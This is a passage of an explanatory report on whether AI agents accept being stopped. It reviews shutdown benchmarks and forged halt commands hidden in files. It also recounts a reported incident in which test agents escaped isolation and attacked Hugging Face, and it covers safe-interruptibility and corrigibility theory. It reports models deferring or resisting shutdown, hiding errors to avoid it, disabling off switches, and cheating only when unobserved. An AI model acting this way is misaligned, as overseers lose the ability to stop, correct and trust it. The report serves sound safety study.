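| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 96.0% |
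| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 77.0% |

Four of the seven models were non-compliant in at most about 1% of tests in every collection. In the tests with signed requests, a model was non-compliant if it deferred, rejected the request or issued further task commands. Empty and garbled replies were counted separately, which is why DeepSeek was non-compliant in 8.5% of Terminal-Bench tests but stopped in only 71.5%. An agent that gives no usable answer is still running, so the share of stops matters more to a hospital than the non-compliance rate.

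Biyani and colleagues report that Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5% when requests came as plain text without a signature to check. That increase is exaggerated, because the tests without signatures counted every reply that didn't choose to stop, defer or reject as non-compliant, including empty and garbled ones. The share of stops is a fairer comparison. Six models stopped more often on Terminal-Bench when they could check the signature, but DeepSeek stopped less often. The longer instructions may have given it more ways to reply in the wrong format.

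The model sometimes failed to comply even after checking a request's signature. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant replies came after the model received confirmation that the request was genuine, and most of these replies were deferrals.

### Forged requests

An agent that stops whenever it reads an order to stop is easy to sabotage. Biyani and colleagues forged the human overseer's emergency halt and hid it in files and database results that the agent read while working. The halt was again unsigned, but this time stopping was the wrong response. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok in 15, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12, Fable in one and Qwen in none. Models that complied readily with genuine requests were generally easier to stop with forged ones.

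An attacker could put the hidden text in a referral letter and make the hospital agent stop with the insulin orders half written, without breaking into the hospital's systems. The grid agent's operators would have even more reason to require a signature, since a false stop could remove frequency control within seconds. But a signature check helps only if the agent uses it. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always stopped on Terminal-Bench but checked the signature in only 6.9% of tests.

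### Reasons the models gave

A separate model sorted the non-compliant replies by stated reason. Its categories fit under the explanations above if misunderstanding also includes cases where a model agreed to stop but chose "defer".

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 26.4% | 27.4% | 33.8% |
| Misunderstanding the request or how to comply | 6.6% | 1.2% | 19.2% |
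| Doubting the sender | 10.2% | 39.3% | 25.4% |
| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 4.8% | 8.2% | 12.4% |

The model that sorted the replies answered eight questions about each one, such as whether the agent put its task first. None of the questions covered whether the agent wanted to keep running, so that explanation's absence from the table isn't evidence against it. The table also records only what the models wrote, which may not be what caused their behaviour.

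The reasons for not complying varied with the request. On Terminal-Bench, the reason given in 71% of non-compliant replies to the production outage was that it looked suspicious, while in 48% of those to the scheduler's signal it was that the task came first. Kimi took the budget warning as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another test, it confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine, then put off shutting down because it had a finished fix to submit.

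Some of the apparent resistance was confusion about the available commands. On SWE-chat, Qwen did not comply with 18.2% of direct orders to stop. In nearly half of all non-compliant replies to that order, the model accepted the shutdown and then chose "defer". Most of the non-compliant replies came from Qwen. A hospital could prevent much of this confusion by giving its agent one unmistakable way to stop.

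Non-compliance also depended on timing. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last tenth, partly because more models wrote that they had nearly finished. New patients keep arriving, so the hospital agent's work never finishes and it could always give this reason.

### Whether the models could recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Biyani and colleagues had two other models read the transcripts and estimate the probability that each came from an evaluation. SWE-bench transcripts scored 0.95 on average and Terminal-Bench ones 0.98. SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 with it, so the request itself made them look much more like tests.

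The judges gave the SWE-chat tests a score of 0.79 and genuine conversations from another collection an average of 0.81, so on this measure the tests looked no more artificial than real use. These scores don't show what the tested models recognised, though.

Other limits of ShutdownMod matter more for hospitals. The tests blocked the models' commands, so they didn't show what a model would have done after refusing to stop. A model's choice to stop also didn't show that all its background tasks would end. Every test began with a shutdown request, so an agent that avoids shutdown by persuading its operators never to request it would still have scored as fully compliant.

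### The Hugging Face incident and developers' tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez writes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

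The incident shows that agents can escape the controls meant to contain them, and that the people who stop them may not know whose agents they are. An investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so the incident doesn't show that they resisted shutdown.

OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none. The test didn't measure whether a model accepts being stopped, so a hospital can't infer from this result whether Astra would hand over its work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, also describes how OpenAI monitors its internal use of the model and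 alerts staff who can halt the model's work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports weaker alignment than in its more capable models. A small extra shutdown test by Biyani and colleagues was consistent with this. Given the direct order without a signature on 50 SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 22 and Opus 5 stopped in all 50.

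Newer models may be harder to test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentions being under evaluation significantly more often than earlier models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, so stated reasons like those in ShutdownMod would be less informative.

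### A test for hospitals and control rooms

No published shutdown test seems to take place in a hospital or a grid control room. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists health care and energy among the fields that still need investigation. Existing tests give some idea of how a hospital agent would respond to an order to stop, but they rarely include cases where stopping is dangerous.

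A hospital test should vary how dangerous it is for the agent to stop. Researchers could build a simulated record system and ask the agent to stop either when nothing is pending or after it has filed the order to end a patient's insulin drip but before it has filed the order for her injection. The signed request and everything else would stay the same. If the agent stopped in 99% of the safe cases and 80% of the dangerous ones, the gap would show how much the harm of stopping affects its compliance.

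The scoring rule has to allow useful delay. Under ShutdownMod's rule, an agent that deferred for one second to file the injection would have failed. Researchers could instead allow a fixed period, such as ten seconds, and a short list of actions, and count any longer delay or other action as resistance. They would also need a second kind of request that allows no delay, for cases such as the merged patient records.

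Researchers need to score the handover separately, because an agent could stop on time but leave out half of the pending orders, or list only those that make the shutdown look dangerous. They control the simulation, so they would know every order and planned check and could see which ones the agent reported. Nurses could then work from the agent's list for the rest of a simulated shift while the researchers record every missed or repeated dose.

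To test whether an agent tries to prevent its own shutdown, the researchers would have to start the simulation before anyone considers one. They could plant a wrongly merged record and compare two groups of runs. In one group, the agent has read that staff shut down agents that report such errors, and in the other, that staff correct the error and leave the agent running. If the agent reports the error less often in the first group, it is probably hiding mistakes to avoid shutdown.

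The grid agent produces no text, so researchers would have to compare its actions. They could run it through the same simulated afternoon twice, once with a shutdown planned for 18:00 and included in its input data, and once without. If it let the battery run lower in the run with the planned shutdown, it might be making itself harder to replace. The same simulator could record every target the agent sent after the stop and how far frequency moved before the fallback took over.

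Fable 5 was never non-compliant in 3,000 Terminal-Bench tests, but this does not rule out failures. If the tests had been independent, the true non-compliance rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. The tests came from only 50 tasks, so the uncertainty is greater. If a hundred hospitals each stopped their agent once a week, they would make 5,200 stops a year, and a 0.1% rate would mean about five failures.

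## Safe interruptibility in learning agents

The models in those shutdown tests had finished their training. The grid agent continues to train on operating data, which includes the times engineers take control. Over months, it could learn to avoid the conditions in which engineers step in, even if no one tells it their plans.

A learning agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not change the policy it eventually learns. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute formally defined this property in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016).

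"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside, which matters more to its owner. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Working outside then earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The interruptions therefore teach the robot to stay indoors, even though the rewards match the owner's priorities.

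A learning agent may also learn to seek interruptions. Suppose the engineers who take over from the grid agent can use reserve power stations that the agent can't. Grid frequency then improves whenever they step in, and the agent might learn to let the frequency drift until they do.

### The interruption operator

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour and not as an event in its surroundings. Their scheme has three parts:

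- The *initiation function*, I, gives the probability that an interruption should start, based on everything that has happened so far. It might be 1 when an engineer has pressed a button and 0 otherwise.
- The *interruption policy*, π_INT, is what the agent does while interrupted, such as holding the battery's output steady.
- The sequence θ_t, between 0 and 1, limits how often the agent actually switches to the interruption policy when it should.

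The *interruption operator* combines these with the agent's own policy, π. After a history h, the probability that the agent takes action a becomes

INT(π)(a | h) = θ_t × I(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t × I(h)) × π(a | h)

If an engineer presses the button and θ_t is 0.9, the agent holds its output nine times in ten and otherwise carries on as before.

The theory requires the stop button to fail sometimes, for example one time in ten. If engineers always took over in a certain situation, the agent would never learn the value of its own actions there. The probability that an interruption takes effect, θ_t, therefore starts below 1 and rises towards 1.

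A policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence θ_t rising to 1 for which

value of the best possible policy − value of the agent's policy → 0

Both values are calculated from the situation the interrupted agent has actually reached, on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. The strong version of the definition requires the gap between them to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. However often it has been interrupted, the agent should eventually act as well as it would if no more interruptions were coming.

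### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table with an entry for every situation and action, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each step, the agent moves one entry part of the way towards a new estimate:

new entry = old entry + α × (reward + γ × value of the next step − old entry)

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves, and γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning and Sarsa differ in the value they use for the next step. Q-learning uses the highest entry in the next situation, whatever the agent does there. Sarsa uses the entry for the action the agent takes. It is named after the data needed for each update (state, action, reward, state, action).

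Suppose the grid agent has two plans for the evening. Plan A leads to a point where the agent's best action is worth 10, but half the time engineers take over there and hold the output, which is worth 2. Plan B never reaches that point and is worth 7. For simplicity, there is no reward along the way and no discounting.

If the agent currently values plan A at 8 and α is 0.1, Sarsa lowers that value to 8 + 0.1 × (2 − 8) = 7.4 after an evening with a takeover. After an undisturbed evening, it raises the value to 7.4 + 0.1 × (10 − 7.4) = 7.66. If takeovers happen on half the evenings, the value eventually settles near 6, the average of 10 and 2. This is below plan B's value of 7, so the agent switches to plan B and the engineers no longer get a chance to take over. With these figures, the agent makes that switch once takeovers happen on more than three evenings in eight.

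Q-learning raises the entry from 8 to 8.2 even after a takeover, because the best action at that point is still worth 10. The entry climbs to 10, and the agent keeps to plan A.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa with a small change. The modified version, *Safe-Sarsa*, updates its table with the action its own policy would have chosen, even if the engineers made the agent do something else.

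Q-learning's good result depends on which action engineers log when they take over. If they log the action carried out, the 2 goes into the entry for holding the output and does no harm. If they log the command the agent sent before they replaced it, the 2 goes into the entry for the agent's best action and lowers that entry to 6.

| Method | What it learns from after a takeover | Value of plan A | Plan chosen |
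|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | The engineers' action | 6 | B |
| Safe-Sarsa | The action its own policy would have chosen | 10 | A |
| Q-learning, logging the action carried out | The best action available | 10 | A |
| Q-learning, logging the command sent | The best action available, wrongly marked down | 6 | B |

### Tests in gridworlds

Leike, Martic and colleagues ran into this logging problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) when they tested safe interruptibility on a small grid. The agent lost a point per step and gained 50 for reaching a goal. Its path led through a cell that, half the time, froze it until the run ended. The agent could disable the freezing by stepping on a button first.

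*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the grid and gives the scores. The direct route earns 42 points in 8 steps if nothing freezes the agent, and the route via the button earns 38 in 12. A frozen agent loses about 100 points by the end of the run. The direct route therefore averages −29, so an agent that simply maximises reward should press the button.

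One of the two agents, A2C, learned to press the button. The other, a neural-network form of Q-learning called Rainbow, did not, but only because Leike and colleagues had changed their code so that Rainbow learned from the action carried out instead of the one it proposed. This was an early test on a very simple task. Researchers have since returned to it with language models, for example in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026).

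Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns the value of its own behaviour, as Sarsa and A2C do, or of the best behaviour, as Q-learning does. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) found that this distinction doesn't predict the result. A version of Sarsa much like Safe-Sarsa evaluates its own policy and still doesn't disable the off switch. Langlois and Everitt say the result depends on the objective that the algorithm satisfies in the long run. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those with the most total reward, learned to disable the switch.

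That finding probably matters more now than the theorem about Q-learning. Developers often train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which also adjust a policy to raise its total reward. Leike and colleagues list these methods among those that are not safely interruptible unmodified, though a simple change sometimes helps. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

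Langlois and Everitt also built a test in which a supervisor simulates the agent's policy before a real task and aborts the task if the simulated agent cheats. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and cheated in the real task. The Q-learning agent cheated in both, so the supervisor kept catching it and it earned little reward. Langlois and Everitt consider that outcome preferable because it lets the overseer see that the reward has a flaw. Engineers who override a Q-learning grid agent would likewise see it repeat the mistake, whereas an agent that maximises reward might make the mistake only where they don't look.

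### The cost of ignoring interruptions

In the example, the engineers take over half the time, so plan A yields 6 on average. The Q-learning agent still keeps choosing plan A over a plan that yields 7, and it has no reason to prepare for a takeover.

Suppose plan C follows plan A but keeps some charge in the battery for the engineers. This lowers the value of the agent's best action from 10 to 9 and raises the value of a takeover from 2 to 6.

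| Plan | Undisturbed | With a takeover | Average if engineers take over 50% of the time | Average at 80% | Q-learning's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 9 |

At 50%, plan C is best for customers. Sarsa finds it, while Q-learning stays with plan A and never keeps the reserve. At 80%, Sarsa moves to plan B and avoids the engineers again. Sarsa learns both to prepare for takeovers and to avoid them from the same experience, so an algorithm that discards this experience learns to do neither.

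Safe interruptibility therefore keeps interruptions from distorting what an agent learns, but it doesn't provide an orderly handover. A safely interruptible hospital agent would not learn to avoid being stopped between two insulin orders. It also wouldn't learn to order the injection before ending the drip, because it acts as if it will never be stopped, so the hospital would still have to bundle the two orders.

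Orseau and Armstrong recognise this gap. They describe an agent that people either interrupt for an hour every night at 2 a.m. or notify before a stop. They say the agent should arrange its tasks so that the stop does little damage, and that this "may require a completely different solution".

A related weakness is that a safely interruptible agent may not preserve equipment that matters only during a stop. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, class safe interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference, which a later section covers, and note that an indifferent agent needn't have any incentive to preserve such equipment. The grid agent might let the data link to the conventional control program fail, because the link adds nothing to frequency control while the agent is running. Safe interruptibility also doesn't stop an agent from making itself indispensable, which Carey and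 Everitt point out is a way to avoid shutdown.

An agent that ignores interruptions can also ignore damage to itself. In another of the 2017 grids, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random. When Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on both grids, the two that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that disabled the switch avoided it. On a power grid, a battery controller that cuts output when it overheats changes the agent's commands much as an engineer does, so an agent that ignores takeovers may ignore overheating too. Langlois and Everitt suggest logging the agent's original command when the change comes from the agent's own condition, so that Q-learning takes the damage into account. Engineers would then have to distinguish these changes from human takeovers in their data, because logging both the same way would be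 wrong for one of them.

Interruptions can also harm an agent's performance once it is back in control. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies drones whose policy keeps a running memory of the flight. After an override, that memory held less information about the task, and the drone flew worse and was more likely to collide. Three redesigned policies were more robust to overrides and performed as well as the original when uninterrupted.

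### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem for Q-learning describes the agent's behavior in the limit of unlimited time and gives no bound on how long the agent may keep avoiding interruptions. In one schedule that meets the theorem's conditions, the agent explores at random with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a situation, and θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, is 1 − 1/√n. Under this schedule, the stop button still has a one in ten chance of failing on the 100th visit.

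Learning under this schedule can be extremely slow. Suppose the grid agent has ten possible outputs and engineers press the button every time a certain situation occurs. On the nth visit to that situation, the agent has a 1/(10n) chance of trying any given output that neither it nor the engineers favour. These probabilities add up to infinity, as the proof requires, but the expected number of tries after a million visits is only about 1.4. A million visits take at least 46 days at one visit every four seconds. Engineers can choose constants that make the button more reliable from the start, but the agent then tries such outputs even less often.

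Exploration is a worse problem than speed on a live power grid or hospital ward. The agent has to try every action in every situation repeatedly, including draining the battery just before the evening peak or withholding insulin from a patient who needs it. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which is false once a patient has died. In another gridworld, Leike and colleagues gave agents a continuous reading of their distance from water that would destroy them. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times.

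Grid engineers can move exploration into a simulator, but the guarantee then applies only to the simulated grid. They can also freeze the policy before deploying it. Orseau and Armstrong note that an agent can learn the best policy first and become interruptible afterwards, and that the difficulty lies with agents that keep learning. A frozen grid agent can't learn from takeovers, but it also can't adapt when a new power station opens, so engineers would have to retrain it periodically in the simulator. Simulating a hospital ward is much harder than simulating a grid because the simulator would have to reproduce how patients respond to treatment.

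*Enter the Matrix* (2017) explains that switching off learning during an interruption, though simpler, isn't enough, because the interruption still cuts short the run in which the agent collects reward. Even without any information about the button, the agent could discover through random actions that runs last longer after it has locked a door or disabled the operator. The paper proposes moving the agent into a simulation when someone presses the button, so that it continues to receive reward as if nothing had happened. A grid agent leaving the simulation would have false information about the battery's charge, which engineers would need to correct before returning control.

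Orseau and Armstrong's most general result is for an idealised agent that plans from a model of the world. It works through a list of all computable environments and follows the best plan for the first one that fits its experience, except during bursts when it explores at random. They prove that a version of this agent meets the weak definition, which counters the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption. However, no computer could run the agent, and the proof covers only worlds without chance events.

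Safe interruptibility also depends on keeping interruptions out of the agent's model, but a practical planner may well model the people around it. If the grid agent's model includes the engineers and their habits, the agent can work out that plan A is worth 6 before anyone has interrupted it. A hospital agent could do the same after reading a maintenance calendar. Correct bookkeeping during training wouldn't prevent either agent from doing this.

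### Several agents learning together

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes control and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision. Both cars get more reward when they travel fast, so Bob's car learns to follow closely. Adam's brakes still work, but he becomes too afraid to use them, even on snow.

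Something similar could happen on a grid. If engineers at one utility avoid overriding their agent when the neighbouring utility's battery is nearly empty, the neighbour's agent might learn to keep the battery nearly empty.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares an agent with the best possible policy, but when there are several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* in terms of individual learning steps. Interruptions must still let the agents explore enough, and they must not affect how an agent updates its table for any given combination of current tables, situation and action.

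Agents can meet this definition with an ordinary method such as Q-learning if they observe everyone's actions, but not if they see only their own. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if their choices match. If operators often force the second agent to choose 1, the first learns that 0 rarely earns a point, but it can't tell that the interruptions are the reason.

El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by signalling every agent whenever any agent is interrupted and deleting the interrupted steps from the training data. The deletion is safe only if interruptions depend on the situation and the chosen action, not on what happens next. If engineers labelled a step as interrupted only when it ended in a voltage alarm, deleting those steps would leave no alarms in the data. Separate utilities would also have to share their interruption signals in real time.

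Exploration becomes slower still, because the proof relies only on steps when all the agents explore at once. If four agents each explore 10% of the time, they all explore together on one step in 10,000. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe their schedules as a worst case, in which operators try to interrupt every agent at every step. They expect faster schedules to work in practice.

### Two meanings of interruptibility

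The Singapore Consensus companion report of 2026 uses "interruptibility" more broadly to mean that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so. The 2016 definition instead describes what the agent learns after it is interrupted.

An agent can be interruptible in the broad sense without being safely interruptible in the 2016 sense, and vice versa. A hospital agent with a protected stop button and a complete undo log would be interruptible in the broad sense, but if it keeps learning, it might find that staff pause it after it reports a wrongly merged record, and start reporting fewer of these errors. A grid agent trained by Q-learning could be safely interruptible in the 2016 sense even if operators could not restore the previous generation schedule.

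Newspapers described Orseau and Armstrong's work as Google's "big red button". El Mhamdi and colleagues object that installing a kill switch is technically easy, and that the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it. That is fair for a program in a laboratory, but for a battery that disconnects when it loses its signal, it is also hard to build a switch that people can use safely.

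Agents can also mishandle changes to their instructions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six language models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions or failed to update the website to match the new request. If a bed manager cancelled a transfer halfway through, a hospital agent with this weakness might drop the transfer but leave the bed reserved.

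## Corrigibility through the agent's preferences

A safely interruptible agent doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, but it may still hide a mistake or let its stop button break. *Corrigibility* is the broader property of accepting correction and shutdown and keeping the mechanisms for both working. Researchers have tried to build it into an agent's preferences, so that the agent gains nothing by interfering with correction or shutdown. Most of their proposals suit an agent that people can stop without causing harm, which is not true of the hospital agent or the grid agent.

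### Four conditions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term for agents that meet at least four conditions:

1. *The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.* When staff stop the hospital agent at 03:00, it stops, and preferably gives them a list of pending orders.
2. *It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive the people in charge of it.* It doesn't delete one of the two blood groups in a merged record to avoid suspicion, or choose its warnings to make a stop look dangerous.
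3. *It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report the damage.* If a software update disables the stop button on one ward, the agent tells the IT department, even if nobody has asked about the button.
4. *It preserves people's ability to correct it, even as it creates other agents or changes itself.* If it starts a secondary agent to chase discharge letters, that agent has to obey the stop button too.

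Soares and colleagues argue that penalising each breach leaves the agent's motive in place. If the hospital agent still gains by misleading staff, a penalty for false statements gives it a reason to look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover, such as filing a true report where nobody will read it. Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that has no such motive. They regard failure to make an agent corrigible as sufficient reason to give up on a project.

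"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) reduces the problem to a shutdown button in order to study it exactly. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause a press, create only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise do its ordinary work as well as it can.

### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very capable AI could take control of the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to if it were indifferent to the explosion.

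Soares and colleagues put a version of this idea into a formula. In their model, the agent acts, people press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It values the result as

U_N, if nobody presses the button

U_S + f(a), if somebody does

U_N scores the agent's ordinary work, U_S scores how well it shuts down, and f(a) is a compensating term that depends on the agent's first action, a:

f(a) = expected U_N if nobody presses − expected U_S if somebody presses

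The term adds the value the agent would have expected from continuing and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. Both outcomes then have the same expected value.

The hospital agent that could withhold an error report illustrates this effect. As before, it expects an outcome worth 100 if it runs through the night and 20 if staff stop it. Withholding the report lowers the outcome's value by 10 whether or not staff stop the agent, and reduces the probability of a stop from 0.5 to 0.2. The agent could also report the error and keep a handover list for staff, which would lower the value of its ordinary work by 1 but raise the value of a stop from 20 to 40.

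| Action | Value if it runs | Value if stopped | Chance of a stop | Expected value without f | f | Expected value with f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the error | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Withhold the report | 90 | 10 | 0.2 | 74 | 80 | 90 |
| Report it and keep a handover list | 99 | 40 | 0.5 | 69.5 | 59 | 99 |

The compensating term removes any gain from lowering the chance of a stop, so withholding the error report would only lose the agent 10 points, and it reports the error. Without the term, the agent does best by withholding the report.

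The compensation has to change with the value the agent expects from continuing to run. A fixed bonus of 80 for shutting down would be right on this night, but the agent would gain by preventing a stop on a busier night, when running is worth 130, and by causing one on a quiet night, when running is worth 90. The point from which the expected value is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent only the value it would expect once it has already reached the button. Such an agent may still gain by taking a route that avoids the button.

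### Why an indifferent agent doesn't prepare

The table also shows the main weakness of utility indifference. The handover list makes a stop 20 points better, but the compensating term cancels those 20 points. Keeping the list still loses a point from ordinary work, so the agent doesn't keep it. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up any value from ordinary work to improve a shutdown, no matter how large the improvement.

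Until someone presses the button, the indifferent agent acts as if nobody ever will, so it won't spend even a second repairing a broken button. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It wouldn't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines halt safely on command. Similarly, the grid agent could run its battery almost empty for a tiny improvement in frequency, even though its fallback needs 20 megawatt-hours in reserve.

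An indifferent agent can also gain by arranging to be stopped when things go badly. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss, but the same reasoning applies to a grid. Suppose an easy evening is worth 10 to the agent, a hard one is worth nothing, and the two are equally likely. If the agent does nothing to influence when it is stopped, it expects 5. If it sets an alarm that makes operators stop it on every hard evening, all the evenings without a stop are easy ones, worth 10. The compensating term makes a stop worth as much as the average evening without one, so a stop is also worth 10, and the agent now expects 10. Operators would lose the agent on the evenings when frequency is hardest to control.

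*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, avoids some of these failures. Carey and Everitt explain that the agent values each action in two imagined cases, one where people stop it and one where they don't, and ignores its influence over which case occurs. If both cases count equally, reporting the error with a handover list is worth 69.5, reporting it without the list 60, and withholding the report 50, so the agent reports the error and keeps the list.

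This is an improvement for a hospital, but designers have to choose the weights carefully. With these figures, the agent keeps the list only if the stop gets more than about 5% of the total weight. If designers set the weight to the true frequency of stops, perhaps one night in a hundred, the agent would drop the list again.

Carey and Everitt also find that a causally indifferent agent has no incentive to keep people properly informed. Suppose that checking a suspicious record would take the hospital agent a minute, and that the check's only use would be to help staff decide whether to stop the agent. The agent treats their decision as fixed, so although it has no reason to hide an error in the record, it skips the check that could reveal one.

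Later papers claim stronger results. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds a penalty term and lists conditions, including some on the system's physical design, under which an agent meets six requirements. It also points to later work in which an agent that provably meets all six may still lobby people for other reasons. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that it claims works for any goal. The method covers every part of the shutdown-button problem except the creation of other agents, for which the paper offers an extension.

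### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving agents preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), so that they have no preference between stopping and carrying on. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, and its length is how long the agent runs. The hospital agent may prefer a good night to a bad one if both end at 07:00, but it has no preference between any night that ends at 03:00 and any night that ends at 07:00.

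Thornley calls this lack of preference a *preferential gap*. Unlike indifference, it can persist when one option improves. If the agent were indifferent between a short night and a long one, one more well-placed patient in the long night would make it prefer the long night. An agent with preferential gaps violates Completeness, the assumption in Thornley's theorems that it can rank any two prospects.

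*Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for this with DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The more often the agent has already chosen a run length, the smaller the reward for choosing it again. In a simplified version, a run earns 1 if the agent collects everything it could in that time, and each earlier run of the same length cuts the reward by a tenth. Four long runs then earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, while two long and two short ones earn 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8. An agent that can't remember its earlier runs does best by choosing the length at random and working as well as it can within it.

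Thorstad describes the gridworlds that Cullen and colleagues used. The agent moves around a small grid to collect coins, and it can step on a button that makes the run longer. Two scores measure the result:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(length) × (expected coins at that length / most coins the best policy could expect at that length)

Neutrality is highest when the agent makes every length equally likely. With two possible lengths, it is 1 for an even split, 0.47 if the agent chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is 1 if the agent does as well as possible at each length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both, so the method can produce this behaviour in a simple setting.

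In the hospital, an agent that compared its options separately for each possible length of the night would report its error. Withholding the report makes the night 10 points worse whether it ends at 03:00 or 07:00. Nothing offsets this loss, because the agent doesn't count a lower chance of being stopped as a gain.

The agent could also have a reason to prepare a handover. Of two nights in which it is shut down at 03:00, it can prefer the one in which staff receive a complete list of pending orders. Designers would have to reward the handover in training, since an agent rewarded only for assigning beds has no reason to prepare a list. A utility-indifferent agent wouldn't give up anything to prepare one, even if its designers rewarded the handover.

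A greater concern is that an agent could interfere with shutdown without sacrificing any of its other goals. A fully neutral agent chooses at random how long it runs before shutdown. If the hospital agent could postpone a stop just by sending one message, it might send the message half the time.

### The cost to performance

Thorstad objects that these preferences make an agent perform worse. He compares its reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: either the authorities will jail you or they won't, and in both cases you would be better off with the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the trained agent does its best at each length but ignores its power to change the length.

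Suppose a short run has one coin and a long run has 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100 coins, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5. Both have a Usefulness of 1. The neutral agent's loss has no upper limit, because the long run in a gridworld can contain any number of coins.

Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their Usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and that the expected number of coins is a better measure of the latter. Thorstad sees this as compromising competence for safety.

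Part of that loss is intended, since a hospital wants its staff to decide how long the agent runs. The objection is stronger when people would want the agent to keep itself running. If the grid agent's server starts to overheat at 17:00, an agent with no preference about how long it runs has no reason to warn anyone before the evening peak. Operators would need separate equipment to monitor the server.

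### Saving charge for tomorrow

The grid agent is a harder test because it has to plan ahead. Suppose it can use the battery's charge tonight or save it for tomorrow's peak demand, and that operators may stop it at midnight.

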